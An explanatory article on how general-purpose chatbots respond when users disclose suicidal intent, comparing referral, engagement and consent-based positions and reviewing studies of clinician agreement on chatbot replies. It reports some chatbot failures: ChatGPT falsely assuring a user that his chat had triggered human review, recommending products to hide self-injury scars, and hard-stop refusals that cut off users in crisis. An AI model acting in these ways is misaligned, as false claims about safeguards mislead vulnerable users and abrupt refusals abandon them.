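# How a chatbot should respond when a user discloses suicidal intent and clinicians disagree

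## Suicidal intent, crisis care and chatbots: the basics

A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers typed messages on almost any subject. The companies do not market these programs as health services, but people use them to talk about their troubles, and some write that they intend to kill themselves. The program replies within seconds, so its developer has to decide beforehand how it should respond.

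Clinicians give developers conflicting advice. Some hold the referral view, that a chatbot's main duty is to move the person promptly to human help. Others hold the engagement view, that the chatbot should keep talking, ask directly about the suicidal thoughts and support the person while it offers human help. They disagree mostly about timing, emphasis and whether anyone else should learn of the disclosure. One common design, the hard stop, gives the user a crisis number and ends the conversation.

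### From ideation to an attempt

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of being dead or of killing oneself. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead without thinking of bringing it about, and active when the person thinks of killing themselves. Suicidal intent is a stated or implied aim to act on such thoughts, with or without a plan. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) describe a range from passive ideation through active ideation, planning and intent to preparatory behaviour and an attempt in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people with lived experience of suicide and self-harm.

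People don't always go through these stages in order, and they can move toward crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation. Some risk factors hardly change, above all past attempts and past self-harm, which are the strongest predictors. Many others can change in an evening, as when someone gets into legal trouble or, after days alone, comes to feel like a burden on the family. Protective factors also change, and they are more than the absence of risks. A person who is depressed and has just suffered a loss may still hold back from suicide because of a child, a faith or a close friend.

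A message about wanting to die therefore shows a person's state at one moment. A chatbot that judges risk from the first message alone can miss someone who gets worse forty messages later, or keep treating someone as an emergency long after the worst has passed. Saltz and Leibowicz describe the same worry among clinicians, some of whom doubt that anyone should assign a patient a risk level at all, because every method is poor at predicting who will attempt suicide.

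People may also injure themselves without wanting to die, to relieve acute emotional pain or to communicate distress. Clinicians treat this differently from suicidality. Dialectical behaviour therapy, which has some of the strongest evidence for reducing both self-injury and suicide attempts, teaches people who self-injure other ways to cope with the pain, and may add more intensive safety planning for people who are suicidal. But the two often occur in the same person over time, and past self-injury raises the risk of later suicide. They can also be very hard to tell apart from typed text alone.

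### The tools of crisis care

Clinicians often place a person on this range with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or Columbia scale, a set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour that lets different services describe severity in the same terms. Its five levels of ideation run from a wish to be dead to active thoughts with a specific plan and the intent to carry it out. Suicidal intent, as defined above, begins at the fourth level, where the person has some intention of acting but no worked-out plan.

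A crisis line, such as the 988 Lifeline in the United States or Samaritans in Britain, is a telephone, text or chat service where trained people talk with those in crisis. Anthropic's help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes such services as immediate support rather than ongoing therapy. Callers can stay anonymous, and responders generally keep what they hear confidential unless they believe someone faces an immediate and serious risk.

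In that case a crisis line may use active rescue, which means sending emergency services to a person in imminent danger, without their consent if necessary. This is the most contested of the four tools. Some people avoid crisis lines, or tell no one, because they fear that police will come or that a hospital will hold them against their will.

A safety plan is a short written plan, made with the person, that lists warning signs, coping steps, contacts and ways to keep dangerous means at a distance. Anthropic links its users to a digital version from the nonprofit Koko, which takes about five minutes, and recommends that they make one when they feel steadier. As Saltz and Leibowicz point out, telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. It is also not a warm handoff, in which the first helper connects the person directly to the next one.

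### What stands between a user and a reply

What a user sees on the screen comes from several systems, and the language model is only one of them.

The developer first shapes how the model answers. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes two ways it does this for Claude: reinforcement learning, which rewards appropriate answers during training, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that Claude receives before each conversation on Anthropic's own site. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with empathy, and direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to professional help. This training can become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages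 later, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

A separate model called a classifier runs alongside the main model and labels messages or conversations, for example as showing suicide risk. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against the main model's safety training. Anthropic uses one to scan conversations for possible suicidal ideation, including in fiction, and to show a banner with helplines. Anthropic tells users that the banner does not come from Claude. After the banner appears, it is not shown again for about two hours.

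Because of this separation, a model may write as if it controls the safety systems around it even when it does not. In a case that Futurism reported and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler analysed, ChatGPT assured a user that his conversation had set off an internal moderation flag, but it could not trigger a human review. A suicidal person who read such a message could reasonably believe that help was coming.

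The product layer is everything the company builds around the model, including banners, age settings and memory. Anthropic requires users of Claude's app to be 18 or over. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, announced in August 2026, applies stronger protections by default to users under 18, and parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive safety alerts. Without memory, a model cannot connect a disclosure of suicidal intent in one chat with a question in a new chat that looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries" to address this. These are short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious safety concern arises.

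Human reviewers see a small fraction of conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI described human review only for threats to other people, and said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a broader approach, in which an adult user can name a trusted contact whom the company may alert in a crisis. An automated system flags the conversation, and the company sends an alert only after a small trained team has reviewed it. OpenAI aims to finish that review in under an hour. Reviewers may not be able to keep that pace, since the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

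Each layer can fail while the others work. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, but no parental alert arrived. OpenAI replied that linking can take hours to activate and that most tests had probably ended by then. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Reuters, the testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough.

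The best measure of how much the outer layers matter is a comparison of the same models with and without them. Developers also sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build products on the model without the original app. In *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 suicide-related questions, 100 times each through both the app and the API. They counted how often the replies gave specific information instead of refusing, redirecting to a crisis resource or offering only general safety language.

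| Clinicians' rating of the question | Direct answers in the consumer app | Direct answers through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Very high risk | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High risk | 48.4% | 80.1% |

The gap is large, so a test of ChatGPT's app is weak evidence about a companion app that runs on the same model. The study does not show which part of the app causes the difference. It also used questions about suicide, many of which can be answered directly without harm, so its figures do not measure how chatbots respond when users say they intend to die.

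### The chatbot's position and the clinician's

Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, an NPR story from August 2026, describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal, but she had told ChatGPT, in a log of nearly 1,800 pages. She had used a popular prompt to make it act as a therapist named Harry. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step list that included professional help, a safety plan and the 988 number.

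NPR showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a nonprofit for people with suicidal thoughts. She said she would have first asked about the suicidal thoughts, including what they had been like that day, when the first one came, and what had happened just before it. A chatbot can ask those questions too, but it is less able than a psychologist to act on the answers.

A clinician can take a history, while most AI systems have no access to a user's past attempts and no safe way to ask for medical records. A chatbot can usually tell which country a user is in, which is enough to choose a helpline, but it seldom has an address that an ambulance could use. Clinicians also accept a duty of care, with enforceable legal rules about when they must act, but it is still disputed how far the law binds a chatbot's developer in a similar way. A clinician can telephone a patient who misses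 the next appointment, but when a user closes the chat window, usually nobody finds out whether that person is safe.

Chatbots also have real advantages. A chatbot is available at four in the morning, costs little or nothing, and shows no shock. By some estimates, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, and some of them have only a chatbot to turn to at that hour. People who avoid crisis lines because they fear active rescue may also be more open with a program that cannot send the police.

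Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, concludes from the same fact that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have reached people who could have helped. She may be right, but a single case cannot show what would have happened otherwise, and people hid suicidal thoughts from their families and therapists before chatbots existed.

Saltz and Leibowicz raise the possibility that a chatbot could act as a "gatekeeper", a more modest role suggested by one participant in the consultations for the Partnership on AI workshop. Suicide prevention programmes already train ordinary people as gatekeepers, who learn to ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. A gatekeeper doesn't need the person's medical file or provide treatment.

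### How many people

The most widely used estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The second figure is a share of messages and uses a broader definition, so it can't be converted into a number of people.

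ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that the share amounted to 1.2 million people a week. In August 2026, NPR applied the same share to 900 million users and got 1.35 million. By December 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese item that relays Bloomberg. If the share has held, that makes 1.8 million a week, but this extrapolates from a percentage more than a year old, and both the users and the product have changed since. User counts can also exceed the number of people, because one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes.

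The percentage is uncertain because, as OpenAI explains, even a good detector produces many false alarms when it looks for something rare. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose that 15 of every 10,000 users really do express suicidal planning or intent, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 13 or 14 of the 15, along with about 100 people who expressed no such thing. Counting the flags would give a share of 1.1%, about seven times too high. OpenAI says that it tolerates some false positives in order to catch more real cases, and that its estimates may change materially. It published no margin of error for the 0.15% figure, which is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

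The number also does not show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, because any service with a billion users will have many suicidal users, whatever its effect on them. Platformer cites a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

Even less public data is available for other chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* puts Gemini at over 750 million active users, by Google's count, and Claude at between 18 and 30 million, and criticizes the companies for revealing so little about mental health use. Applying ChatGPT's 0.15% to either would be a guess, because people may well use different chatbots for different problems.

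## The case for referral and the case for continued conversation

Each person counted in those figures gets a reply, whatever the true number is. Clinicians who advise on that reply draw on two older practices, gatekeeper training and crisis listening, the second of which teaches volunteers to stay with a caller and hear them out. Both were developed for human helpers, so anyone using them for a chatbot has to decide which parts still apply.

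### Moving the person to human help

The referral view takes its method from gatekeeper training, such as the widely taught course Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR). Paul Quinnett, a clinical psychologist, first described QPR in 1995 and modelled it on the CPR that bystanders give after a cardiac arrest. In an hour or two, people learn to notice warning signs, ask directly whether someone is thinking of suicide, listen, persuade the person to accept help, and refer them to it. As part of the referral, trainees learn to accompany the person and to have names, numbers and addresses ready, according to *QPR Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention*, an entry from the Suicide Prevention Resource Center in the United States.

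In his paper on the theory of QPR for the QPR Institute, Quinnett bases his argument mainly on suicidal people whom health services missed. At one university of 43,000 students, five died by suicide in one academic year, and no campus health service knew any of them. He also argues that helpers should act quickly on imperfect information, because a suicidal person may already have chosen a day and the helper can't tell how close it is. That will mean questioning some people who aren't suicidal, which Quinnett calls "a necessary burden we can all bear". He wants professionals, rather than ordinary people, to assess risk.

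Quinnett's reasons for asking about suicide outright matter for chatbots. Many suicidal people only hint at their intent. Quinnett suggests that a hint can be a test of whether the listener cares enough to ask what it means, and that a listener who lets it pass may seem to confirm that the person is a burden. He also cites a Swedish study of people who had attempted suicide, in which relatives most often met even a clear statement of intent with "almost total silence". Quinnett was writing about families, but a chatbot that gives a phone number and then refuses to go on leaves its user with something close to that silence. QPR is therefore a poor argument for the hard stop, even though both end in a referral.

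Gatekeeper training also fits a chatbot imperfectly. The course exists largely to find people whom nobody has noticed, but someone who discloses suicidal intent to a chatbot has already come forward. Quinnett believes that the person most likely to prevent a suicide is someone the suicidal person already knows, which a chatbot is not. He also acknowledges that research on the effectiveness of gatekeeper training remains limited.

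*AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) takes a much stricter version of the referral view for teenagers. The American nonprofit Common Sense Media produced the assessment with psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teenage accounts where available. The testers posed as young people with various mental health conditions, 13 in all, sometimes in a single message and sometimes over a long conversation.

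All four chatbots had improved at responding to a single explicit statement about suicide. They generally gave crisis lines, took the statement seriously and urged the user to tell a trusted adult. They did much worse when the signs emerged gradually over a conversation. When one tester hinted at self-injury in a long chat and then asked for help hiding scars, ChatGPT recommended pharmacy products. Claude was better than the others at connecting scattered signs and resisting attempts to change the subject, though the assessors still judged it unsafe for teenagers.

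The assessors concluded that teenagers should not use chatbots for emotional support. When a chatbot detects a mental health concern, they want "rapid handoff to appropriate human care". The chatbot should give crisis resources, press the user to contact a trusted adult, and then "end the conversation or redirect firmly to human support". They object to follow-up questions, even kind ones. For example, they criticise an offer to stay with the user while the user works out whom to contact, which they see as putting engagement ahead of an urgent handoff. A supporter of the engagement view would probably consider the same offer good care.

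Their main worry is that a teenager who feels better after an evening with a chatbot may wait longer to tell a parent or a doctor, and get worse in the meantime. In a Common Sense Media press release (2025), Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, called the chatbot "a substitute for—rather than a bridge to—real-world support networks".

The tests are good evidence that those models missed gradual warning signs. They are weaker evidence for ending the conversation, because the assessors did not follow real teenagers and could not see whether those who were firmly redirected called anyone. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also run on newer models now. But a product built for therapy is not automatically safer. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) tested five AI therapy apps in more than 3,100 exchanges and found them frequently no safer than general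 chatbots.

One argument for referral is that an untested service with no follow-up should not become the place where a suicidal person gets care, even if it never misses a sign. Saltz and Leibowicz note that general-purpose chatbots lack clinical validation. Users' reports that a chatbot helped them do not resolve this concern. A clinician who took part in the Common Sense Media tests compared such reports to a patient saying that only cannabis helps their anxiety. A doctor can believe the patient and still not recommend cannabis as treatment.

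The psychiatrist Allen Frances, an emeritus professor at Duke University, thinks chatbots should be "contraindicated for suicidal patients", according to Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) by Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who specialises in suicide. He thinks that chatbots can strengthen self-destructive thoughts and push people to act on them by validating whatever they say.

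Many suicidal people will write to a chatbot anyway. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist to whom NPR showed Sophie Rottenberg's log, about how it should respond. She wants chatbots to connect these users with other people. She explains that people in an acute crisis have a kind of tunnel vision and see only an escape from the pain, but are unlikely to feel as strongly about suicide a few days or even a few hours later. In her view, the chatbot should therefore help the person through the next ten minutes, offer to connect them with 988, and stay with them until someone answers, sharing calming steps while they are on the line. It should steer them towards people more firmly the more distressed they are, and remind them each time that it is a machine.

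### Keeping the conversation open

Supporters of the engagement view think that being heard is itself a form of help. Samaritans, a British charity, says in *Our mission vision and values* that exploring feelings relieves distress and helps people to understand their options. Its volunteers keep calls confidential, because people who feel safe are more open. They also avoid giving directions, because "telling people what to do takes responsibility away from them". According to Nightline Association, a body for student listening services, Samaritans asks about suicide in every call.

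Samaritans also values human contact, however, and has not endorsed chatbots as listeners, so a developer can borrow its way of listening but can't claim its approval. In the strategy it published in September, Samaritans (2026) promises callers "trained volunteers who will always listen". In an earlier policy briefing, *AI Chatbots* (2026), the charity warns that a chatbot's apparent empathy has no understanding or accountability behind it. The charity would let chatbots help people practise particular skills, such as communication, but not simulate friendship or therapy. Its own panel of people with lived experience had more mixed views. Some found chatbots comforting, and some saw them as "better than nothing" for people who need support out of hours.

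Clinicians have further reasons to keep talking. Under a British approach called suicide mitigation, clinicians should take every suicidal thought seriously and respond with compassion. They should not sort people into those who need attention and those who don't, because risk prediction has a poor record. Many suicidal people are ambivalent, and a compassionate conversation may be enough to tip them back towards safety. Compassion also improves the assessment, because patients hide things from a clinician who seems hostile or bored.

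In suicide mitigation, the clinician and patient normally write the safety plan together, but as the patient's suicidal thoughts become more serious and the protective factors fewer, the clinician takes more control and may arrange a hospital admission. This is similar to Whiteside's advice that a chatbot should be more directive as distress rises.

Collaborative suicide-focused therapy gives the patient an even larger share of the work. In the Collaborative Assessment and Management of Suicidality, or CAMS, a therapist uses the Suicide Status Form to guide and monitor treatment. The therapist and patient "coauthor" the treatment plan, according to the training course *Suicide Interventions and Treatment Planning for Clinicians*. CAMS-care's *Suicide Risk* counts five randomised trials and calls CAMS the best-supported treatment for suicidal thoughts, while crediting other therapies with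 reducing attempts. CAMS-care sells training in the method, so it has a financial interest in that assessment. The trials support detailed, collaborative talk about suicide as part of a structured treatment by clinicians, but they do not show what the same talk would achieve with a chatbot.

Supporters of continued conversation object most to chatbots that cut the conversation off. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, from about spring 2025, Hepburn reported a complaint by John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, that a chatbot usually answers "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else" when someone says they are suicidal and need help. Hepburn tried such a message on Claude and got a notice that she had reached her message limit, with no crisis information. Torous did not think chatbots were ready for people in crisis, but he expected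 this to change as companies accepted more responsibility and risk.

*Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) suggests that hard stops might be "a missed opportunity" because they cut short a conversation that could have helped. The researchers made this suggestion in their discussion section and did not test it. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to rate replies that a clinician might give to a suicidal patient, and all three rated the replies more favourably than expert suicidologists had. The researchers point out that judging a reply is a different skill from holding the conversation.

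Saltz and Leibowicz go further and argue that a chatbot may do harm by cutting off a conversation in which it could have helped, "effectively abandoning a user in a moment of crisis". According to their February 2026 review of company policies, Gemini still redirected users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation when Google's systems judged a prompt very likely to concern suicide or self-harm.

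Freedenthal thinks that when someone works up the nerve to say they want to die and the listener refuses to discuss it, the refusal can feel like rejection. She also thinks that treating suicide as a forbidden subject encourages secrecy. A reader who commented on her article had confided in a wife who left, then in relatives who called the police, and finally in Gemini, which offered only a hotline. Freedenthal writes on Speaking of Suicide that she would rather people talked with ChatGPT than with nobody, provided that its developer can train it never to assist or encourage suicide. She also tells readers to talk to a human.

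### Help only with consent

Some peer-support groups take a third position and reject any intervention that the person has not agreed to, including active rescue. The Listening Place, a British charity whose volunteers offer suicidal visitors regular listening support, comes close to this. It generally passes on what a visitor has disclosed only at the visitor's request, because it believes that people should be free to make their own choices. Many ordinary helplines partly follow this approach. Few trace calls, according to the Nightline Association.

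The argument is partly about autonomy and partly about the fear of active rescue that keeps some people silent. One reader told Freedenthal that ChatGPT had saved her life after her partner died by suicide, because she could say she was suicidal without anyone calling the police. The fear is greater in some groups than others, and Saltz and Leibowicz heard particular concern about active rescue for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence.

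One objection to this is that a person in an acute crisis may refuse help in a state of mind that will pass within hours, and Whiteside's account of tunnel vision supports that objection. But a fast referral does not have to be a forced one, and she does not conclude that a chatbot should call the police. She told Frances that her coalition of clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience had urged AI companies to avoid "carceral responses", meaning those that resemble policing or detention.

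For a chatbot's developer, consent is mostly an issue with alerts. Alerting a trusted contact fits the consent position fairly well because the user chose that person in advance, though someone in crisis may no longer want the alert sent. An automatic alert to a teenager's parent is much harder to reconcile with that position.

### The common ground and the main dispute

Nobody in this dispute wants a chatbot to help with suicide methods. Whiteside insists that it refuse every time, and Freedenthal accepts chatbot conversations about suicide only on that condition. Everyone in the dispute also wants a chatbot to take even a vague disclosure seriously and to keep human help available, although the consent position lets the person decide whether to accept that help.

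Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what the user would have done otherwise. If a long talk with a chatbot replaces a call to a friend, advocates of referral are right to want it kept short. If the user would have sat alone all night, ending the talk removes their only company. Both cases presumably occur, and a developer usually can't tell from a message which one it is. A strict handoff is easier to defend for teenagers than for isolated adults, because teenagers are more likely to have a responsible adult nearby.

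As long as a model's safeguards weaken in long conversations, every further exchange adds some risk. If models improve, there will be less reason to keep conversations short, but better models won't fix the lack of follow-up.

AI companies could remove part of the disagreement by paying for human support. On Speaking of Suicide, Freedenthal proposes that they hire permanent teams of social workers and psychologists, who could take over when a user intends to act soon. Whiteside wants the companies to fund crisis services such as 988, so that their staff are ready for direct handoffs. With either arrangement, a chatbot could refer a user without leaving them alone.

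### Three replies to one message

Suppose Dana, an adult in the United States, writes to a general-purpose chatbot at eleven at night: "I've decided I won't be here after this weekend. Please don't give me a hotline, last time they sent the police. My sister thinks I'm fine. I just don't want to be alone with it tonight." The message implies suicidal intent without quite stating it, gives a time, and turns down a referral before the chatbot offers one. Dana and the replies below are invented.

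On the referral view, a good reply might be:

> I'm glad you told me. Are you thinking of killing yourself? If yes, or even maybe, please be with a person tonight, because I'm a machine and I can't check that you're safe. After last time, I can see why you don't want a hotline. Could you ring your sister now? You could say, "I'm not fine, can you stay on the phone with me?" If you can't reach her, you can call or text 988 and ask at the start what would lead them to send someone. If you think you might act tonight, call 911.

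This reply follows QPR by asking about suicide and trying to overcome Dana's objection, and it doesn't invite her to keep chatting. Common Sense Media's advice for teenagers would probably rule out even the opening question. A hard stop would give her only the 988 number, even though she had asked not to be given a hotline.

On the engagement view, the chatbot might write:

> That's a lot to carry while everyone thinks you're fine. Are you thinking of killing yourself this weekend? You can tell me plainly. I'd like to hear what today was like, and what made this feel decided. I'm a program, so I can't be there with you, but we can keep talking tonight. While we do, would you please put some distance between yourself and anything you might use to hurt yourself? I won't push the hotline, but you can call or text 988 if you change your mind. In a while, I'd like us to think about what you could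 tell your sister.

The chatbot still offers human help, but as part of a longer conversation. A developer who wants it to reply this way must ensure that no message limit cuts Dana off ten minutes later and that the safeguards keep working for as long as she keeps writing.

On the consent position, the reply might be:

> Thank you for telling me this after what happened last time. Are you thinking of killing yourself? You can say so here, and nobody will contact the police or your sister because of it. If you'd like to talk to a person, I can help you look for a crisis line that doesn't send anyone without the caller's agreement. You can check that with them before you give your name. If you'd like your sister to know, I can help you work out what to say. What would help most right now?

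A company can let its model make that promise only if its reviewers and alert systems will carry it out, since the model can't guarantee that they will.

All three replies include a direct question to Dana about whether she is thinking of killing herself. They differ on four decisions a developer has to make before Dana writes.

| Decision | Referral view | Engagement view | Consent position |
|---|---|---|---|
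| When to refer | In the first reply, as its main purpose | In the first reply as an offer, then more firmly as the danger rises | When the person wants it, with an honest account of what each service may do |
| Whether to assess risk | Ask about suicide, notice urgency, and leave the full assessment to professionals | Ask directly and explore the thoughts, in order to plan with the person | Ask in order to understand, and never to justify overriding the person |
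| Whether to go on after a refused referral | Only to deal with the objection and try again; with teenagers, redirect firmly or stop | Yes, and talk about the reasons for the refusal | Yes, and accept the refusal |
| Whom to tell | Urge the person to tell someone they trust now; supporters differ on alerts without consent | Work out with the person whom to involve; many allow exceptions in an emergency | Nobody without permission |

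## How far clinicians disagree about the same reply

Clinicians who disagree about chatbots in general may still agree about a particular reply. Several research teams have tested this by having clinicians independently score the same replies. Agreement ranged from strong to almost none, so it matters what each team asked and how it measured agreement.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It can mislead, because two people who answered at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

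kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Suppose two clinicians read 100 replies and judge whether each one gives a crisis line and whether it says the chatbot is not a clinician.

| Question | Both say yes | Both say no | They differ | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
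|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a crisis line | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Says it is not a clinician | 1 | 89 | 10 | 90% | 89% | 0.11 |

The two clinicians agree on 90% of replies for both questions. Each says yes to the crisis line question half the time, so they would match on about half the replies by chance. Each says yes to the disclaimer question only 6 times in 100, so they would match on about 89 replies by chance. The low kappa on the disclaimer question still reflects at least some real disagreement, because at least one clinician found a disclaimer in 11 replies and the other agreed on only one of them.

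Researchers often measure agreement on scale scores with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. Suppose one psychiatrist scores three replies 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 1, 2 and 3. They rank the replies identically, but the second is always two points harsher. The replies' average scores (2, 3 and 4) have a variance of 1, and the psychiatrists' own averages (4 and 2) have a variance of 2, so the ICC is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 0.33. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. The ICC also falls when all the replies are about equally good, because the real differences between them are small.

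### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. They collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session on the scoring rules and then scored every reply alone, without knowing which model had written it. They produced 1,080 annotations, each with eight scores from 1 to 5.

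| What the psychiatrists scored | ICC |
|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.09 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 |
| Correctness | 0.20 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 |
| Relevance | 0.26 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 |
| Active listening | 0.30 |

All eight figures show poor agreement. On the harm scales, this may be partly because the replies differed little. The psychiatrists' average scores for severity of harm ranged from 3.9 to 4.7, where 5 means no foreseeable harm.

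Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed. The psychiatrists' scores deviated by an average of 0.60 of a point on replies about suicidal ideation and 0.57 on self-harm, compared with 0.46 on ADHD. The six most disputed replies all concerned suicide or self-harm. The paper's abstract describes these subjects as the most divisive, but its table shows very slightly more disagreement about hallucinations than about suicidal ideation. The difference between suicidal ideation and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point, so the psychiatrists also disagreed a good deal about the easier subjects.

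Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist. Expert A, who gave the highest scores overall, always asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that avoided harm even if they did little else. Expert B took a position close to the engagement view, looking for empathy and practical next steps because a safe reply can be so cold that "the person closes the chat and doesn't try again". Expert C, who gave the lowest scores overall, cared most about the user's culture and circumstances, which are usually unavailable to a chatbot. None of the three put prompt referral first, so clinicians evidently differ in more ways than appear in the public dispute.

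The clinicians' standards differed most on boundaries. Clinician C gave a high score only when a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, and C gave 92% of the replies a 2. Clinician A required only that a reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that these differences are principled and that more training would not remove them. The interviews support this conclusion for disagreements about boundaries, but the harm scores are harder to interpret. The paper presents C as the psychiatrist who saw the most harm, because C gave the highest scores on both harm scales. But in the printed rubric, high scores mean less harm. If C followed the rubric, C saw the least harm of the three raters, while still finding the replies inadequate as support.

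### Studies that found better agreement

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, a safety benchmark built by the mental health company Spring Health. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot confirmed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic like kappa that works with any number of raters. Alpha was 0.76 when the researchers also included ratings from an LLM judge, a language model that scores replies against the same rubric.

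Even these clinicians disagreed on a quarter of the ratings. When two of them differed, most often one chose "Best Practice" and the other "High Potential for Harm", the two ends of the scale. They disagreed 34% of the time about guiding users to human care, the main subject of the referral dispute.

Clinicians agreed much less in an earlier round of VERA-MH. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations after limited training. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 43% of the time overall, and only 36% of the time when rating whether the chatbot had taken appropriate action.

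In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) split the judgement of a chatbot's final reply into yes-or-no questions specific to each conversation, such as whether the reply gave the 988 number. Three clinicians each answered 2,908 questions, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.64. Kappa was only about 0.03 when the same clinicians labelled replies turn by turn as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and about 0.05 when they said whether they would send each reply. The researchers excluded these labels from their benchmark scores.

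| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Single replies, on eight five-point scales | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Belli and colleagues | 15 clinicians with limited training | Whole conversations, on an early rubric | 43% of paired ratings matched |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 trained clinicians, 3 per conversation | Whole conversations, on a revised rubric | Alpha 0.77; 83% of paired ratings matched |
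| Rein and colleagues, specific criteria | 3 clinicians | Final replies, with yes-or-no questions | Kappa 0.64; 83% of paired answers matched |
| Rein and colleagues, turn by turn | The same 3 clinicians | Individual turns, as safe, ambiguous or unsafe | Kappa about 0.03 |

The statistics are calculated differently, so small gaps between the rows mean little. None of the panels is a representative sample of clinicians. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks, which probably made disagreement more likely. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the study can't separate the effect of an outlook from one person's scoring habits. The study shows that qualified psychiatrists can disagree this much, but not how often they do.

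All six VERA-MH raters worked for the company that built the benchmark, trained on its rubric and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Their agreement score of 0.77 shows that a trained team can apply the rubric consistently, but clinicians from elsewhere might not. Scale AI, the company behind DistressBench, recruits its contributors as paid annotators, and three of them can't show how far clinicians in general agree. The DistressBench results are more useful for comparing agreement across types of question, because the same raters handled every type.

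### Different standards or vague scales

If vague scales cause the disagreement, more precise questions should reduce it. DistressBench supports this, because the same three people went from almost no agreement to fairly good agreement when they had specific criteria. A skewed spread of labels may have lowered the turn-by-turn kappa, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Agreement on VERA-MH also improved greatly between its two rounds, but Spring Health changed the rubric, the training and the raters at the same time, so it's unclear which change helped most.

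*RubricsTree* (2026) offers similar evidence from general health care. When it replaced overall scores with a set of yes-or-no criteria, the ICC between an automated grader and human experts rose from 0.29 to 0.88. These figures do not measure how well the experts agreed with one another.

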